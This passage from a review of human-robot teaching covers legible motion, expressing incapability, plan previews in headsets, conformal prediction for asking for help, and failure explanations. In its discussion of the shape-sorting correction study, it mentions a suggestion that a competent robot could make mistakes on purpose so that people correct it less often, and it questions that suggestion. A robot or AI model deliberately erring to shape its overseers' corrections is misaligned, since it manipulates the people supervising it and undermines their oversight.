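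The written explanations are more informative. Two people sorted 363 of them by the kind of reasoning they contained. Of the 25 participants who gave explanations, 15 mostly referred to costs and trade-offs, and one described "testing my theory of green's value". Only two mostly said that they were copying earlier examples. This supports the assumption that people infer a robot's rewards from its behaviour. It does not rule out Huang's hybrid, since people may rely on remembered examples without mentioning them. Those who reasoned about costs generally predicted the robot better, but they may already have been better at the task.

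### Predicting the robot and correcting it

In all of these user studies of robot explanations, participants succeeded if they predicted what the robot would do. The researchers chose the robot's objective, and participants had no wishes of their own that the robot could get wrong. They had to learn the objective but not improve it.

A teacher who has seen the robot carry coffee 10 cm from her laptop can predict that it will do so again, but she still has to work out what to show it. She might give another careless demonstration, or one at the original desk, where the laptop makes no difference. Participants in the May 2026 study of coffee-carrying robots did not give better demonstrations after watching a rollout.

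Some evidence suggests that people can learn this second step too. Cakmak and Lopes explained the idea behind their search to people choosing demonstrations for a software learner, and those people chose more informative ones. In the laptop example, the advice would be to give a demonstration where someone who cares about the laptop would find it hard to choose between the two routes. The robot's own examples could help the teacher find such a place, since a scene that shows her how much weight the robot gives the laptop is also one where her choice of route would show how much weight she gives it.

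## Moving so that people can read the robot's goal

A teacher watching the robot work has only a few seconds to decide whether to step in, and she first needs to know where the arm is going. Suppose two coasters are on the far side of the desk, and she wants the cup on the left one. The sooner she can tell which coaster the robot is heading for, the more time she has to redirect it.

### Predictable and legible motion

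In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion, which an observer expects if she already knows the goal, from legible motion, which lets her infer the goal quickly if she doesn't. When a robot arm reaches for the left of two coasters, the predictable path is a straight line, but the first part of that line runs close to the line to the right coaster. A legible path swings out to the left first.

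Their model of the observer resembles the noisily rational model. She assumes that the robot prefers short paths, so she compares how far the cup still has to go to each coaster. If both were equally far away at the start, then

P(left) / P(right) = exp(β × (remaining distance to right − remaining distance to left))

The distance already covered cancels out because it is the same for both goals. At β = 5 per metre, she is 70% sure that the cup is going to the left coaster when it is 17 cm nearer to that coaster than to the other.

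The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the motion, with early moments weighted more heavily. The table gives invented probabilities for three moments.

| Moment | Weight | Direct reach | Exaggerated curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Late | 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Legibility score | | 0.58 | 0.79 |

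For the direct reach, the calculation is (3 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.80) / 6.

The curve is longer, and it will surprise someone who already knows the goal. If the direct path measures 1.0 m and the curve 1.2 m, she considers the curve only exp(−5 × 0.2) = 0.37 times as likely as the direct path. A planner that maximised legibility alone would keep making the curve wider. Eventually she would suspect that the cup was going to neither coaster, but the score doesn't account for this because it includes only the two goals. The designer therefore has to limit the extra length.

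The experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that legibility and predictability can conflict. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues later found that people and a robot collaborated more fluently when the robot's motion was legible. In *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions* (2017), Busch, Grizou and colleagues trained a robot without modelling the observer, by rewarding it when it and a person finished a joint task quickly. Its motion became more legible because legible motion let the person start her part sooner.

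A curve in the robot's path that is obvious from above may be hard to see from where the teacher is sitting. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed the observer could see the robot's whole configuration. They instead plan the motion for a particular viewpoint.

Legible motion can also mislead a teacher about the robot's weights. Suppose the laptop is near the straight path, and the robot has learned to give it no weight (w = 0). If the robot takes the detour to show that it is heading for the left coaster, the teacher may think it is avoiding the laptop. Under the noisily rational model from the earlier calculation, her belief in w = 2 rises from 0.50 to 0.82.

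### Showing that the robot cannot do something

If a cup is too heavy for the robot arm to lift, the arm may stop with its gripper on the cup. The teacher may then think the robot has not learned to lift, and demonstrate the lift again. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed a way for a robot to show both what it is trying to do and why it can't, described in *Expressing Robot Incapability*.

Since the gripper is stuck, the rest of the robot acts out the movement. The software takes the movement the gripper should have made, such as 20 cm upwards, and looks for a motion in which the elbow, shoulder and base move the same way while the gripper stays put. It gives each of these parts the score

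distance moved × distance the gripper should have moved × (cosine of the angle between them)^k

A larger k gives more weight to the direction of the movement and less to its size. The robot raises its elbow when the cup is heavy, and moves its body forward when the shelf will not budge. Copying how each part moves in a successful run is a more obvious approach, but it worked less well. It made the robot swing sideways when it was supposed to push.

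In two preliminary studies with 60 people each, participants preferred a fast attempt followed by a slower return, and they preferred three repetitions to one. Another 120 people then watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the robot make these attempts, and half saw it repeat the failing action, for example by reaching for a cup, backing away and reaching again.

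Among people who saw the attempts, 95% picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60% of those who did not. The improvement was largest for pushing and small for the cup, since a robot reaching for a cup is probably trying to lift it. The average rank of the correct cause, out of five, improved from 3.02 to 1.98. These ranks understate how well people understood the cause, because the list also included "not strong enough", a reasonable answer when something is too heavy. People who saw the attempts also explained the goal and the cause correctly more often in their own words.

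The method works only when something blocks the gripper's movement and the robot knows what the gripper was supposed to do. It cannot show that the robot failed to grasp the cup or misjudged where the laptop stood. When both conditions hold, the teacher learns that another demonstration won't help.

### What a pause conveys

A robot can also change the timing of a movement without changing its path. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, first asked 61 people to describe videos of a robot arm handing over a cup. Many used words such as "cautious", "deliberate" or "hesitant", so the researchers included confidence and competence among the ratings in their next experiments.

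Forty people rated slow and fast versions of the movement, with and without a pause. The pause made the robot seem less confident and less competent (both p < .0001). Higher speed made it seem more confident (p = .0013), but the effect was smaller, and speed did not significantly affect perceived competence. In another experiment with 40 people, robots that started fast and then slowed down got better ratings than those with other changes of speed.

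To explain why a pause looks like doubt, Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expect a robot to gather information as it moves, and to gather better information when it is slow or still. The robot then chooses its timing to minimise

k × duration + 1 / final precision

Precision is the inverse of the variance in the robot's belief, so it is high when the robot is sure. Suppose each second carries a penalty of 0.6 and a one-second pause adds 0.5 to the precision. If an unsure robot starts with a precision of 0.5, the pause reduces the second term from 2 to 1, which outweighs the penalty. If a confident robot starts at 1, the term falls only from 1 to 0.67, which is too little to justify the pause. An observer who sees a pause can therefore infer that the robot is probably unsure.

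The model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's average ratings of confidence across eight timings, compared with an average of 0.3 when the researchers fitted it to random data. However, they chose its parameters to fit those same ratings and did not use it to generate new timings.

A pause is probably a better signal of doubt than the speed of a robot's head, which hardly anyone noticed on the PR2. But the comparison is biased towards the pause, because Zhou and colleagues showed people several versions of the arm's motion and then asked them directly about confidence. Slow motion is also ambiguous, since it made people think the cup was heavier. The arm in the videos was not unsure of anything, so the study cannot show whether a teacher who noticed a pause would give the robot the help it needed.

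### Does legible motion improve corrections?

If people can tell sooner where a robot is going, they should be able to correct it sooner and more accurately. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) with 60 people from their university community. Each person supervised a robot arm as it made 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could take hold of the arm at any time to redirect it. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the maximum payment.

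Ten people supervised each of six versions of the robot. A competent robot and an incompetent one each came in predictable, legible and illegible versions. The illegible versions first moved towards holes they were not going to use. Left alone, the competent robot would have succeeded 75% of the time and the incompetent one 25% of the time. In half of its failures, the robot headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the other half it headed for a spot near the right hole.

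Legible motion did not lead to significantly earlier corrections. The robot's competence made more difference, as the averages show.

| Robot | Motion | Time before correction | Share of path remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | Predictable | 13.5 s | 14.2% |
| Competent | Legible | 13.6 s | 16.1% |
| Incompetent | Predictable | 14.3 s | 4.6% |
| Incompetent | Legible | 14.8 s | 4.4% |

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot and correct it later than the incompetent one, but people corrected it earlier. They suggest that people expected more of the competent robot and stepped in as soon as something seemed wrong, while they gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The differences between the two robots are statistically significant, but the tests treated 1,950 corrections by 60 people as independent, which makes the p-values too small.

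On average, people waited until the arm had completed at least 84% of its path. By then the goal is usually clear even from a direct reach, so the early information from legible motion was of little use to them. It also could not have helped much when the robot was going to narrowly miss the right hole.

Legibility also had no significant effect on whether people corrected the right movements. Competence apparently did, but the published rates are hard to believe. According to the paper, people failed to correct 11.3% of the incompetent robot's failures and 2.8% of the competent robot's. It also reports that they unnecessarily corrected 2.0% of the incompetent robot's successful movements and 9.8% of the competent robot's. With 30 people per robot and 64 movements per person, these rates imply 1,287 corrections to the incompetent robot and 608 to the competent one, but the appendix lists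 1,411 and 539.

The most likely explanation is that two measures were mixed up. The paper also reports that 4.1% of the incompetent robot's uncorrected movements were failures, compared with 7.1% of the competent robot's. If these figures are actually the shares of failures that people missed, the counts make sense. People would then have missed a larger share of the competent robot's failures, as the researchers originally predicted, and corrected about 6% of each robot's successful movements.

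This matters for a robot that treats the absence of a correction as approval. The counts suggest that only about 2% of the competent robot's uncorrected movements were failures, compared with about 12% of the incompetent robot's. They don't support Wang and colleagues' warning that the absence of a correction is less reliable when the robot is competent, or their suggestion that a competent robot could occasionally make harmless mistakes on purpose so that people correct it less often.

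The study also measured how precisely people placed the shape and how much force they applied over the course of a correction. Many learning methods assume that people trade precision against effort. Wang and colleagues report a very weak positive correlation between the two, from 0.01 to 0.18 depending on the version of the robot. For the incompetent robot, it was 0.18 with predictable motion and 0.01 with legible motion (p = .0075), so they recommend predictable motion for robots that make many mistakes. However, this difference would not be significant after adjusting for all 11 comparisons in the paper's table, and a weaker correlation does not mean that the corrections were less precise.

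The study had ten people per version, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of legible motion. The robot also never learned anything, so the study cannot show which corrections would have taught it best.

### When a detour looks like a mistake

People may sometimes have mistaken legible motion for an error, judging by how often they corrected the robot. Each version of the competent robot would have failed about 160 times without correction. People corrected the predictable version 175 times and the legible one 211 times, so at least 15 and 51 corrections, respectively, were unnecessary. A few overcautious people could explain the gap, and legibility had no significant effect on unnecessary corrections, but designers should take the possibility seriously.

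An unnecessary correction can also teach the robot something false. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models each correction as a noisily rational choice between the corrected path and the path the robot showed.

Suppose a robot that is unsure, at 50/50, whether the laptop matters takes the detour only to make its goal legible. The teacher, thinking only about the coasters, assumes the robot has made a mistake and pushes it back onto the straight route. With β = 5, this push raises the robot's belief that the laptop does not matter from 0.50 to 0.82.

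To avoid this, the software could compare her correction with the path the robot would have taken without the exaggeration. Here both are the same straight path, so the belief stays at 50/50. But if she meant that the detour around the laptop was unnecessary, the robot would ignore a valid correction. It could ask her what she meant. Wang and colleagues cite *Legibility-Aware Learning from Corrections*, a 2024 paper by Wang and Fitzgerald, as an earlier attempt to account for legibility when modelling human feedback.

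It is better to prevent the misunderstanding. A designer should start with the efficient path, exaggerate it only where two goals are hard to tell apart, and limit the extra length. The curve should not bring the cup near the laptop or point towards a third possible goal. A sentence before the lesson, such as "I swing wide to show which coaster I'm going to", would probably help too, though Wang and colleagues did not test this.

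The designer can then show the motion to people who don't know the goal, stop it early, and ask where the cup is going and whether anything looks wrong. If many of them name the right coaster but also want to grab the arm, the robot should take the direct path and indicate the coaster another way, such as with a light or by saying "left coaster".

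## Showing a plan for correction before the robot acts

In the shape-sorting study by Wang and colleagues, people let the arm complete at least 84% of its path before they stepped in. If the robot shows its plan while the arm is still at rest, the teacher has time to study it and object before the cup gets near her laptop.

The robot generates a plan and decides whether to show it to the teacher. If it does, she approves or edits the plan. After each edit, the robot plans again and shows her the new plan.

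| Step | Choices | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Generate a plan | One plan or several alternatives | All the alternatives share the same wrong weight |
| Decide whether to show it | Always, or only when the robot is unsure | Confident mistakes go ahead unseen |
| Display it | Animation, trail of poses, line or sentence | The display omits the part that will go wrong |
| Accept an edit | Rejection, new goal, constraint or comment | The robot misreads the reason for the edit |
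| Plan again | Change one part or start afresh | The new plan fixes one fault and adds another |
| Show it again | The whole plan or only the changes | The robot skips this step, so nobody sees the new fault |

### Previewing an arm's motion in a headset

*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that lets a user check a planned motion before Baxter, a two-armed robot, carries it out. The user wears a HoloLens, an augmented-reality headset. She moves a virtual gripper to where the real one should end up and says "plan". Software computes a path, the headset draws it over the real table, and the arm moves only when she says "move". If she dislikes the path, she can change the goal or ask for another path. The planner works partly at random, so it will hardly ever produce the same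 path twice, but it gets no information about what was wrong with the last one.

The researchers considered several ways to draw the path. An animation shows every moment of the motion, but early users had to watch it several times to check it all. Drawing every pose at once clutters the view. A line tracing only the gripper's path is quick to read, but it leaves out the elbow, which can also hit something. They chose a trail of a few arm poses that darken towards the end of the motion.

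In a test of the display, 32 people judged whether prerecorded motions would hit blocks on a table. Everyone judged the same 14 motions with the headset, on a monitor showing a 3D model they could rotate, and without a preview. Without a preview, they watched the real arm and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

| Display | Correct judgements | Time per motion | Workload (0–100) |
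|---|---|---|---|
| Headset | 76% | 12.0 s | 35.4 |
| Monitor | 66% | 19.4 s | 42.3 |
| No preview | 60% | Not comparable | 37.1 |

The headset was significantly more accurate than the monitor (p = .001) and 38% faster. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), an earlier account of the same study, reports a time saving of 62%, but that figure is the headset's time as a percentage of the monitor's. The monitor was not significantly better than no preview (p = .065), and people found it harder to use.

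However, some of the headset's advantage may come from a better view of the table rather than of the plan. Monitor users saw the blocks as a cloud of points from a depth camera near the robot, and the researchers had arranged the blocks so that some hid others. Headset users could walk around the real blocks.

Even with the headset, people misjudged about one motion in four, compared with the half they would have misjudged by guessing. Half of the motions in the study ended in a collision, but a working robot should collide much less often. Suppose 5 plans in every 100 are bad, and a headset user judges 76% of the good ones and 76% of the bad ones correctly. She will stop about 4 bad plans but reject about 23 good ones, so about six in seven of her rejections will be mistaken. Checking all 100 plans will take her 20 minutes. The mistaken rejections do little harm if the robot just looks for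 another path, but a robot that learned from every rejection would learn mostly from her errors.

The researchers also noticed that the overlay drifted by several centimetres over a long session, which matters if the cup is going to pass 10 cm from a laptop. The headset drew virtual objects in front of real ones even when the real ones should have hidden them, so a path behind the laptop could look like a path in front of it.

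No participant set a goal or asked for a new path, so the study shows how well people can judge a preview, but not whether they can use one to get the motion they want.

### Planning around a drone

A preview can be useful even when the person has no way to change the plan. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018) had people string beads at six workstations shared with a drone. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Augmented reality enhances robot collaboration* (2018), participants had eight minutes to make as many strings as they could, and had to stop and move away whenever the drone approached. They got more done when a headset showed them where the drone was about to fly.

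Wei (2019), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, a set of seminar slides on the study, gives its design. Sixty people took part, 12 in each of five groups. Everyone wore the headset, but one group saw no graphics. The others saw one of these displays:

- lines to the drone's next destinations, with arrival times, waiting times and speeds
- an arrow along the planned path
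- a virtual eye, in place of the drone, that looked where it was going
- a radar-like map of where the drone was relative to the user

The first three graphics made people significantly more efficient than no graphics, but the radar map, which showed the drone's position but not its plan, did not. People found the drone's intentions clearest with the lines and times, plausibly because someone stringing beads needs to know when the drone will arrive as well as where.

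The same may hold for the coffee cup. If the robot will wait ten seconds before it passes the laptop, the teacher has time to move the laptop, but a path drawn without times would not show her that.

### Correcting a plan in words

Many robots now get their plans from a large language model, which writes the steps as text. Asked to put the coffee on a coaster, it might write:

1. Pick up the cup.
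2. Carry it to the left coaster.
3. Put it down.

The teacher can read this plan in a few seconds without a headset. If she types "the right coaster, please", the software adds her words to the model's input and the model writes a new plan. She can also change the word "left" in step 2 herself. Editing the step is safer because the rest of the plan stays the same, whereas a model that rewrites the whole plan may alter a step she had already approved. If the model does rewrite the plan, the robot should mark the changes.

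Text is a poor way to show motion. Rosen and colleagues point out that speech works for an abstract action such as turning a table, but listing all the joint angles of an arm would be cumbersome and hard to interpret. Step 2 describes both a robot that goes straight past the laptop and one that takes the detour, so the teacher could approve the written plan and the robot could still carry coffee 10 cm from her keyboard. A robot that plans in words should therefore also draw the path for any step where the route matters.

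Language models' wrong plans also tend to sound as confident as their right ones. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) give the example of a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The robot should ask which one, but a model that just writes the most likely plan will pick a bowl.

### Deciding when to ask

If a robot asked about every step, the teacher would soon stop reading the questions. Ren and colleagues developed KnowNo, a method that makes the robot ask only when more than one option meets a measured threshold for plausibility.

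The language model first writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The software then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question and reads off the probability the model assigns to each letter. Comparing letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against longer sentences, which usually get a lower probability just because they have more words.

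These probabilities are not reliable as they stand. An option with a probability of 0.8 may be right much less than 80% of the time. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, deals with this by testing the model on examples where people have already marked the correct option. It then sets a threshold that the correct option usually reaches. With N examples and an acceptable failure rate ε, the threshold is the k-th highest probability that the model gave to a correct option, where

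k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

Suppose there are nine examples, and the model gave the correct options probabilities of 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.12. For a success rate of 80%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.30. For 70% it is 0.45 and for 90% it is 0.12.

Now the teacher says "Put the coffee down over there" and waves at the far side of the desk. Leaving out the fifth option for simplicity, the robot gets these probabilities:

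| Option | Probability | 70% target | 80% target | 90% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. On the left coaster | 0.48 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| B. On the right coaster | 0.34 | Drop | Keep | Keep |
| C. On the closed laptop | 0.13 | Drop | Drop | Keep |
| D. On the floor | 0.05 | Drop | Drop | Drop |

With a target of 70%, only A remains, and the robot heads for the left coaster without asking. With a target of 80%, it asks her to choose between the coasters. With 90%, it also has to ask about the laptop, so a stricter target means longer questions.

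The threshold works because the new case comes from the same source as the nine examples. If all ten cases are ranked by the probability the model gave the correct option, the new case is equally likely to take any of the ten places. In at least eight of them, its probability reaches the threshold of 0.30, so the correct option stays on the list. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

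If the correct option is on the list, the robot succeeds either by carrying out the only option or by asking. The robot is therefore guaranteed to choose the right step in at least 80% of new cases. With only nine examples, that figure is an average over many possible sets of examples, and an unlucky set could give a worse threshold. Ren and colleagues use 400 examples and a slightly stricter threshold, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

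The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the examples, the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, the person answers correctly, and the arm carries out the plan. It also covers the average across all cases, not each kind of case. A robot that meets an 80% target could get every instruction about cups right and most instructions about laptops wrong, if laptops come up rarely enough. In the coffee example, the guarantee covers the choice of coaster but not the route, because none of the options mentions a route.

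In an experiment, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target success rate of 85%. It chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because its arm sometimes failed. It asked for help in 67% of cases. With a simpler method, which adds options in order of probability until their total passes a set level, the robot chose equally good plans but asked for help in 81% of cases. Without any help, it chose the right plan 62% of the time.

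The researchers also tried GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E regardless of their content. The planning success rate stayed at 87%, but the robot would have had to ask for help in 86% of cases. A worse model therefore takes up more of the teacher's time instead of making more mistakes.

Tasks with several steps need a stricter standard. A robot that gets each of five steps right 85% of the time, independently, will get all five right only 44% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score a whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, and set the threshold from those scores. In 50 trials of sorting toy food, with a target of 75%, the robot planned the whole task correctly in 76% of trials and completed it in 74%. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

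The researchers made up the preferences of the person who answered in the food-sorting task, such as preferring fruit to doughnuts. Real teachers will sometimes misread an option or change their minds, and the guarantee does not allow for either. Labelling the examples takes about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for 400 multi-step ones.

### Editing what a larger model produces on the way to an action

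A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. It may do this without showing a plan, leaving the teacher nothing to check before the robot moves. One remedy is to train the model to first produce a plan that people can understand, then base its actions on it. The plan can be a written subtask, a path drawn on the camera image, or a short video of what the model predicts will happen.

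A written subtask, such as "move the cup towards the left coaster", is the easiest kind of plan to edit. The teacher replaces it with "move the cup around the back of the laptop", and the rest of the network acts on the new sentence. This works only if training included similar sentences. If the training data never paired "around the back" with a movement, the phrase may not affect how the robot moves.

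With a drawn path, she can correct the route by dragging the line away from the laptop. But a line on one camera image has no depth, so it may not be clear whether the cup will pass over the laptop or behind it. In Rosen and colleagues' study, people using a monitor could turn the scene to check this, but they were still right only 66% of the time.

A predicted video contains the most detail, including the tilt of the cup, but few people can redraw one. The teacher would instead reject it, choose between several, or describe what should change. Like an animation in the headset, a video may also take several viewings to check. The network can also predict the outcome incorrectly, for example by showing a clean grasp where the real gripper will slip.

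These previews are useful only if the model's actions follow what the teacher sees, which is especially doubtful for written reasoning. A designer can test this by editing the preview and checking whether the motion changes to match. The test should also include repeat attempts without an edit, because a robot that failed once may succeed the next time by chance. RoboPocket avoids part of the problem because its phone display shows the policy's own prediction.

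### Editing a skill instead of one motion

A person who has taught a robot a skill may want to change it later without teaching it again. *ARC-LfD* (Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) presents a headset interface for this. The robot learns a skill from demonstrations as a series of keyframes. Each keyframe describes the range of gripper positions at one stage of the task. The headset draws one gripper for each keyframe, in colours from green to grey to show the order, and marks in red any that break a rule.

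The user can add or edit three types of rule, which require the gripper to stay above or below a certain height, keep a certain orientation, or stay over a certain spot. She sees each rule as a shape in the room, such as a horizontal plane for a height limit, and can line it up with real objects. Then she chooses which keyframes it applies to.

The robot relearns those keyframes by drawing sample positions and discarding any that break the rule. Suppose the samples for one keyframe have heights of 12, 18, 22, 27 and 31 cm, and the user requires at least 20 cm. The robot drops the first two, which raises the average height from 22 to about 27 cm. It then shows her the revised skill, and she can edit it again or approve it.

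This works best if the demonstrations varied in the right way. If the samples had all been close to 12 cm, almost none would pass. In one of the paper's three test cases, the robot had to put a block into a narrow crate that could stand upright or lie flat. A rule about orientation was enough to switch between the two, but the demonstrations had already included different orientations. In the other cases, a rule about height took the arm over a new obstacle, and a rule about position moved a pouring motion to a bowl in a new place.

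All three cases succeeded without new demonstrations, and checking, editing, relearning and approving took an average of 120 seconds per skill. However, the only user was a member of the research team. A newcomer would probably need longer, and might not realise that a height rule would solve the problem. The display shows only the gripper at a series of points, and a motion planner fills in the movement between them, so the user could approve a skill in which the robot's elbow knocks something over.

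Other interfaces let people change the steps of a task. In *Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality* (2018), a robot can open ordinary bottles but fails with a medicine bottle that has a safety lock. An augmented reality headset shows the robot's knowledge as a graph of actions, and its decisions as it works. The user sees that the graph has no step for pushing the cap down and adds one. *Patching interpretable And-Or-Graph knowledge representation using augmented reality* (2021) develops the same approach.

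### What the robot keeps after a correction

Whether a robot learns from a correction it accepts depends on what the correction changes, so a teacher who assumes it has learned may be wrong.

| System | What the person does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rosen and colleagues | Changes the goal or asks for another path | Nothing beyond that motion |
| Ren and colleagues | Picks one of the robot's options | No change to the planner |
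| Luebbers and colleagues | Adds a rule to a skill | The rule, for that skill |
| *Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching* | Adds a missing action | The new step in the robot's knowledge |
| Ngui and colleagues | Moves objects while the robot's motion replays | A learned feature of the reward function |

Suppose a robot has learned w = 0 and previews a straight run past the laptop. If its planner works at random and one path in four stays well clear, the teacher will view four paths on average to find a good one. At 12 seconds each, this takes her 48 seconds, and she has to repeat it every day. A rule that took 120 seconds to set up would save time overall by the third day. But if the rule keeps the cup away from one corner of the desk and somebody moves the laptop to another corner, the rule no longer protects the laptop.

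Only a correction to the objective will carry over to a new desk. The robot can make one by treating her edit as a choice between two routes and updating its belief. After two careless demonstrations, she would have to replace the straight route with the detour twice to return that belief to 50/50, and a third time to raise the probability that w = 2 to 82%. Each time she made the correction, she would see the right route on the screen, but the robot would go on proposing the wrong one.

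Environment edits, where the person moves objects while the robot's motion replays, change the objective from the start. In Ngui and colleagues' extended-reality version, the person can also change an object's properties, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one. They suggest that an edit could also show how much weight she gives a preference, if she stops as soon as the motion becomes acceptable. Suppose she moves the laptop until a 30 cm detour would add only 15 cm of clearance, and then considers the straight route just as good. Her weight on clearance must be 0.30 / 0.15 = 2. The researchers have not yet tested this, and most people would probably push the laptop well out of the way instead of looking for the exact point.

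They did test whether their models could learn to avoid the laptop only when the robot carries an open cup. For this test, they moved the arm and kept the objects still. In half of the motions, the arm carried an open cup away from the laptop. In the other half, it carried a closed cup, and these motions were labeled as having no preference. Two of their models came close to learning that the laptop does not matter when the cup is closed. An older method, which has no input for whether a cup is open, learned the same rule for open and closed cups.

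Keeping every correction would also be a mistake. The teacher may have rejected the straight route because a colleague was leaning over the desk, or because she misjudged the preview. The robot could ask, "Just this time, or whenever there is a laptop?" If she chooses the second, it should preview its plan for a different desk, because at the original desk a robot that had only stored a new path would show the same detour as one that had learned to avoid laptops.

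## Explaining a failure so that a person can repair it

A robot can fail to carry out a good plan even after a teacher has approved it, as the robot in Ren and colleagues' office kitchen sometimes did. When the arm stops with an empty gripper, the person beside it has to work out what went wrong and whether she can fix it.

Suppose the robot reaches for the coffee cup and stops because a sugar bowl leaves no room for its gripper. It could explain this in three ways:

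- "I can't pick up the cup."
- "I can't pick up the cup because the sugar bowl is too close to it."
- "I can't pick up the cup because the sugar bowl is too close to it. Please move the bowl to the other side of the desk."

The shortest version gives only what failed, which she can probably already see, and it may lead her to give a demonstration the robot doesn't need. Once she knows the cause, she can work out a remedy, but it may not be a good one. If she moves the cup instead of the bowl, she may put it where the camera can't see it. The request in the longest version prevents that mistake.

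### Which details help people find the fault

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which details help non-experts. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to move objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The 30 failures combined five objects with six causes, such as the object being missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects. Each cause had one correct remedy.

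The researchers compared four kinds of explanation with no explanation at all. For a hidden cup, the four would be roughly as follows.

| Explanation includes | Example |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the cup. |
| Failed action and cause | The robot could not find the cup because something is hiding it. |
| Last success and failed action | The robot scanned the table but could not find the cup. |
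| Last success, failed action and cause | The robot scanned the table but could not find the cup because something is hiding it. |

Researchers recruited 80 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded ten who diagnosed every failure correctly without help. The other 70 each diagnosed six failures without an explanation, then twelve more with one kind of explanation or none. The researchers used the F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong answers, to measure how much each person improved at identifying the cause and the remedy.

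People improved more at identifying the cause of a failure when the explanation included it than when it did not (p = .014) or when they got no explanation (p = .0012). This is to be expected, since the explanation gave them the answer. Identifying the remedy is a better test because none of the explanations mentioned it. Explanations with a cause helped people find the remedy more than no explanation did (p = .007), but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over explanations without a cause. An earlier study, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), did find that advantage.

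Explanations that mentioned the last successful step also helped people identify both the cause (p = .003) and the remedy (p = .006) better than no explanation did. Again, the paper reports no significant advantage over explanations that left this step out. Das and colleagues recommend including both the cause and the last successful step, but their evidence for including the cause is stronger. The full explanation was especially useful for faults in the robot's hardware or software, which people could not discover by looking at the kitchen.

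The researchers then trained a neural network to write full explanations from the robot's state, such as its distance from the object and which of its actions had failed. After training on kitchen failures, it produced exactly the right sentence for 82% of failures in an office it had not seen. It sometimes confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects", and it also gave these explanations for some failures caused by hidden objects or navigation faults. A user who believed a wrong explanation would rearrange the table without fixing the problem.

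In a second study with 41 people, the network's explanations helped people identify the cause of a failure (p = .0005), but their effect on finding the remedy narrowly missed significance (p = .060). The results for these explanations and handwritten ones did not differ significantly, so Das and colleagues conclude that the network's work as well. With 12 to 15 people per group, this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The researchers had also trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the office failures, the same ones they then showed participants.

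Participants in both studies only had to name a remedy. Carrying one out can be harder, especially if the helper is busy with something else.

### Choosing a request that the helper will understand

If a robot knows how a person could fix a failure, it can ask for that help directly. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex, Knepper and colleagues, 2014) presents a way to word the request. The robots in the study assembled IKEA tables while a motion-capture system tracked every part. Before and after each step, software checked that the parts were where they should be. If a robot had failed to pick up a table leg, for instance, the software looked up what a person could do about it and then searched for a sentence to request that action.

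A sentence can describe the right action and still be ambiguous. The method therefore estimates how likely a helper is to do the right thing after hearing it:

P(needed action | sentence) = fit to the needed action / total fit to all the actions she might take

The fit measures how well the words match the objects, places and movements involved. It comes from a model trained on requests that people wrote for videos of furniture assembly.

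Suppose there are three white legs in the room, and the robot needs the one on the black table. The fits below are invented.

| Request | Fit to the needed leg | Fit to each other white leg | Chance of getting the needed leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the white leg" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The longer request fits the needed leg slightly less well because each added phrase may add uncertainty to the model's estimate. A robot that looked only for the best fit would choose the shorter request and get the wrong leg two times out of three. The longer request has a calculated probability of 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.09 + 0.09) = 0.80 of getting the right leg, so the robot chooses it. Tellex and colleagues point out that this idea is closely related to legible motion.

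The review version of *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* reports an online test in which people read a request and picked which of five videos showed the requested action. "Help me" led to the right choice 21% of the time, about chance. Fixed templates such as "Hand me part 2" reached 47%, sentences that best fit the action 52%, and sentences chosen with the listener in mind 64%. Requests that the researchers wrote by hand did much better, at 94%. Many people confused a leg "near" the black table with one "under" it.

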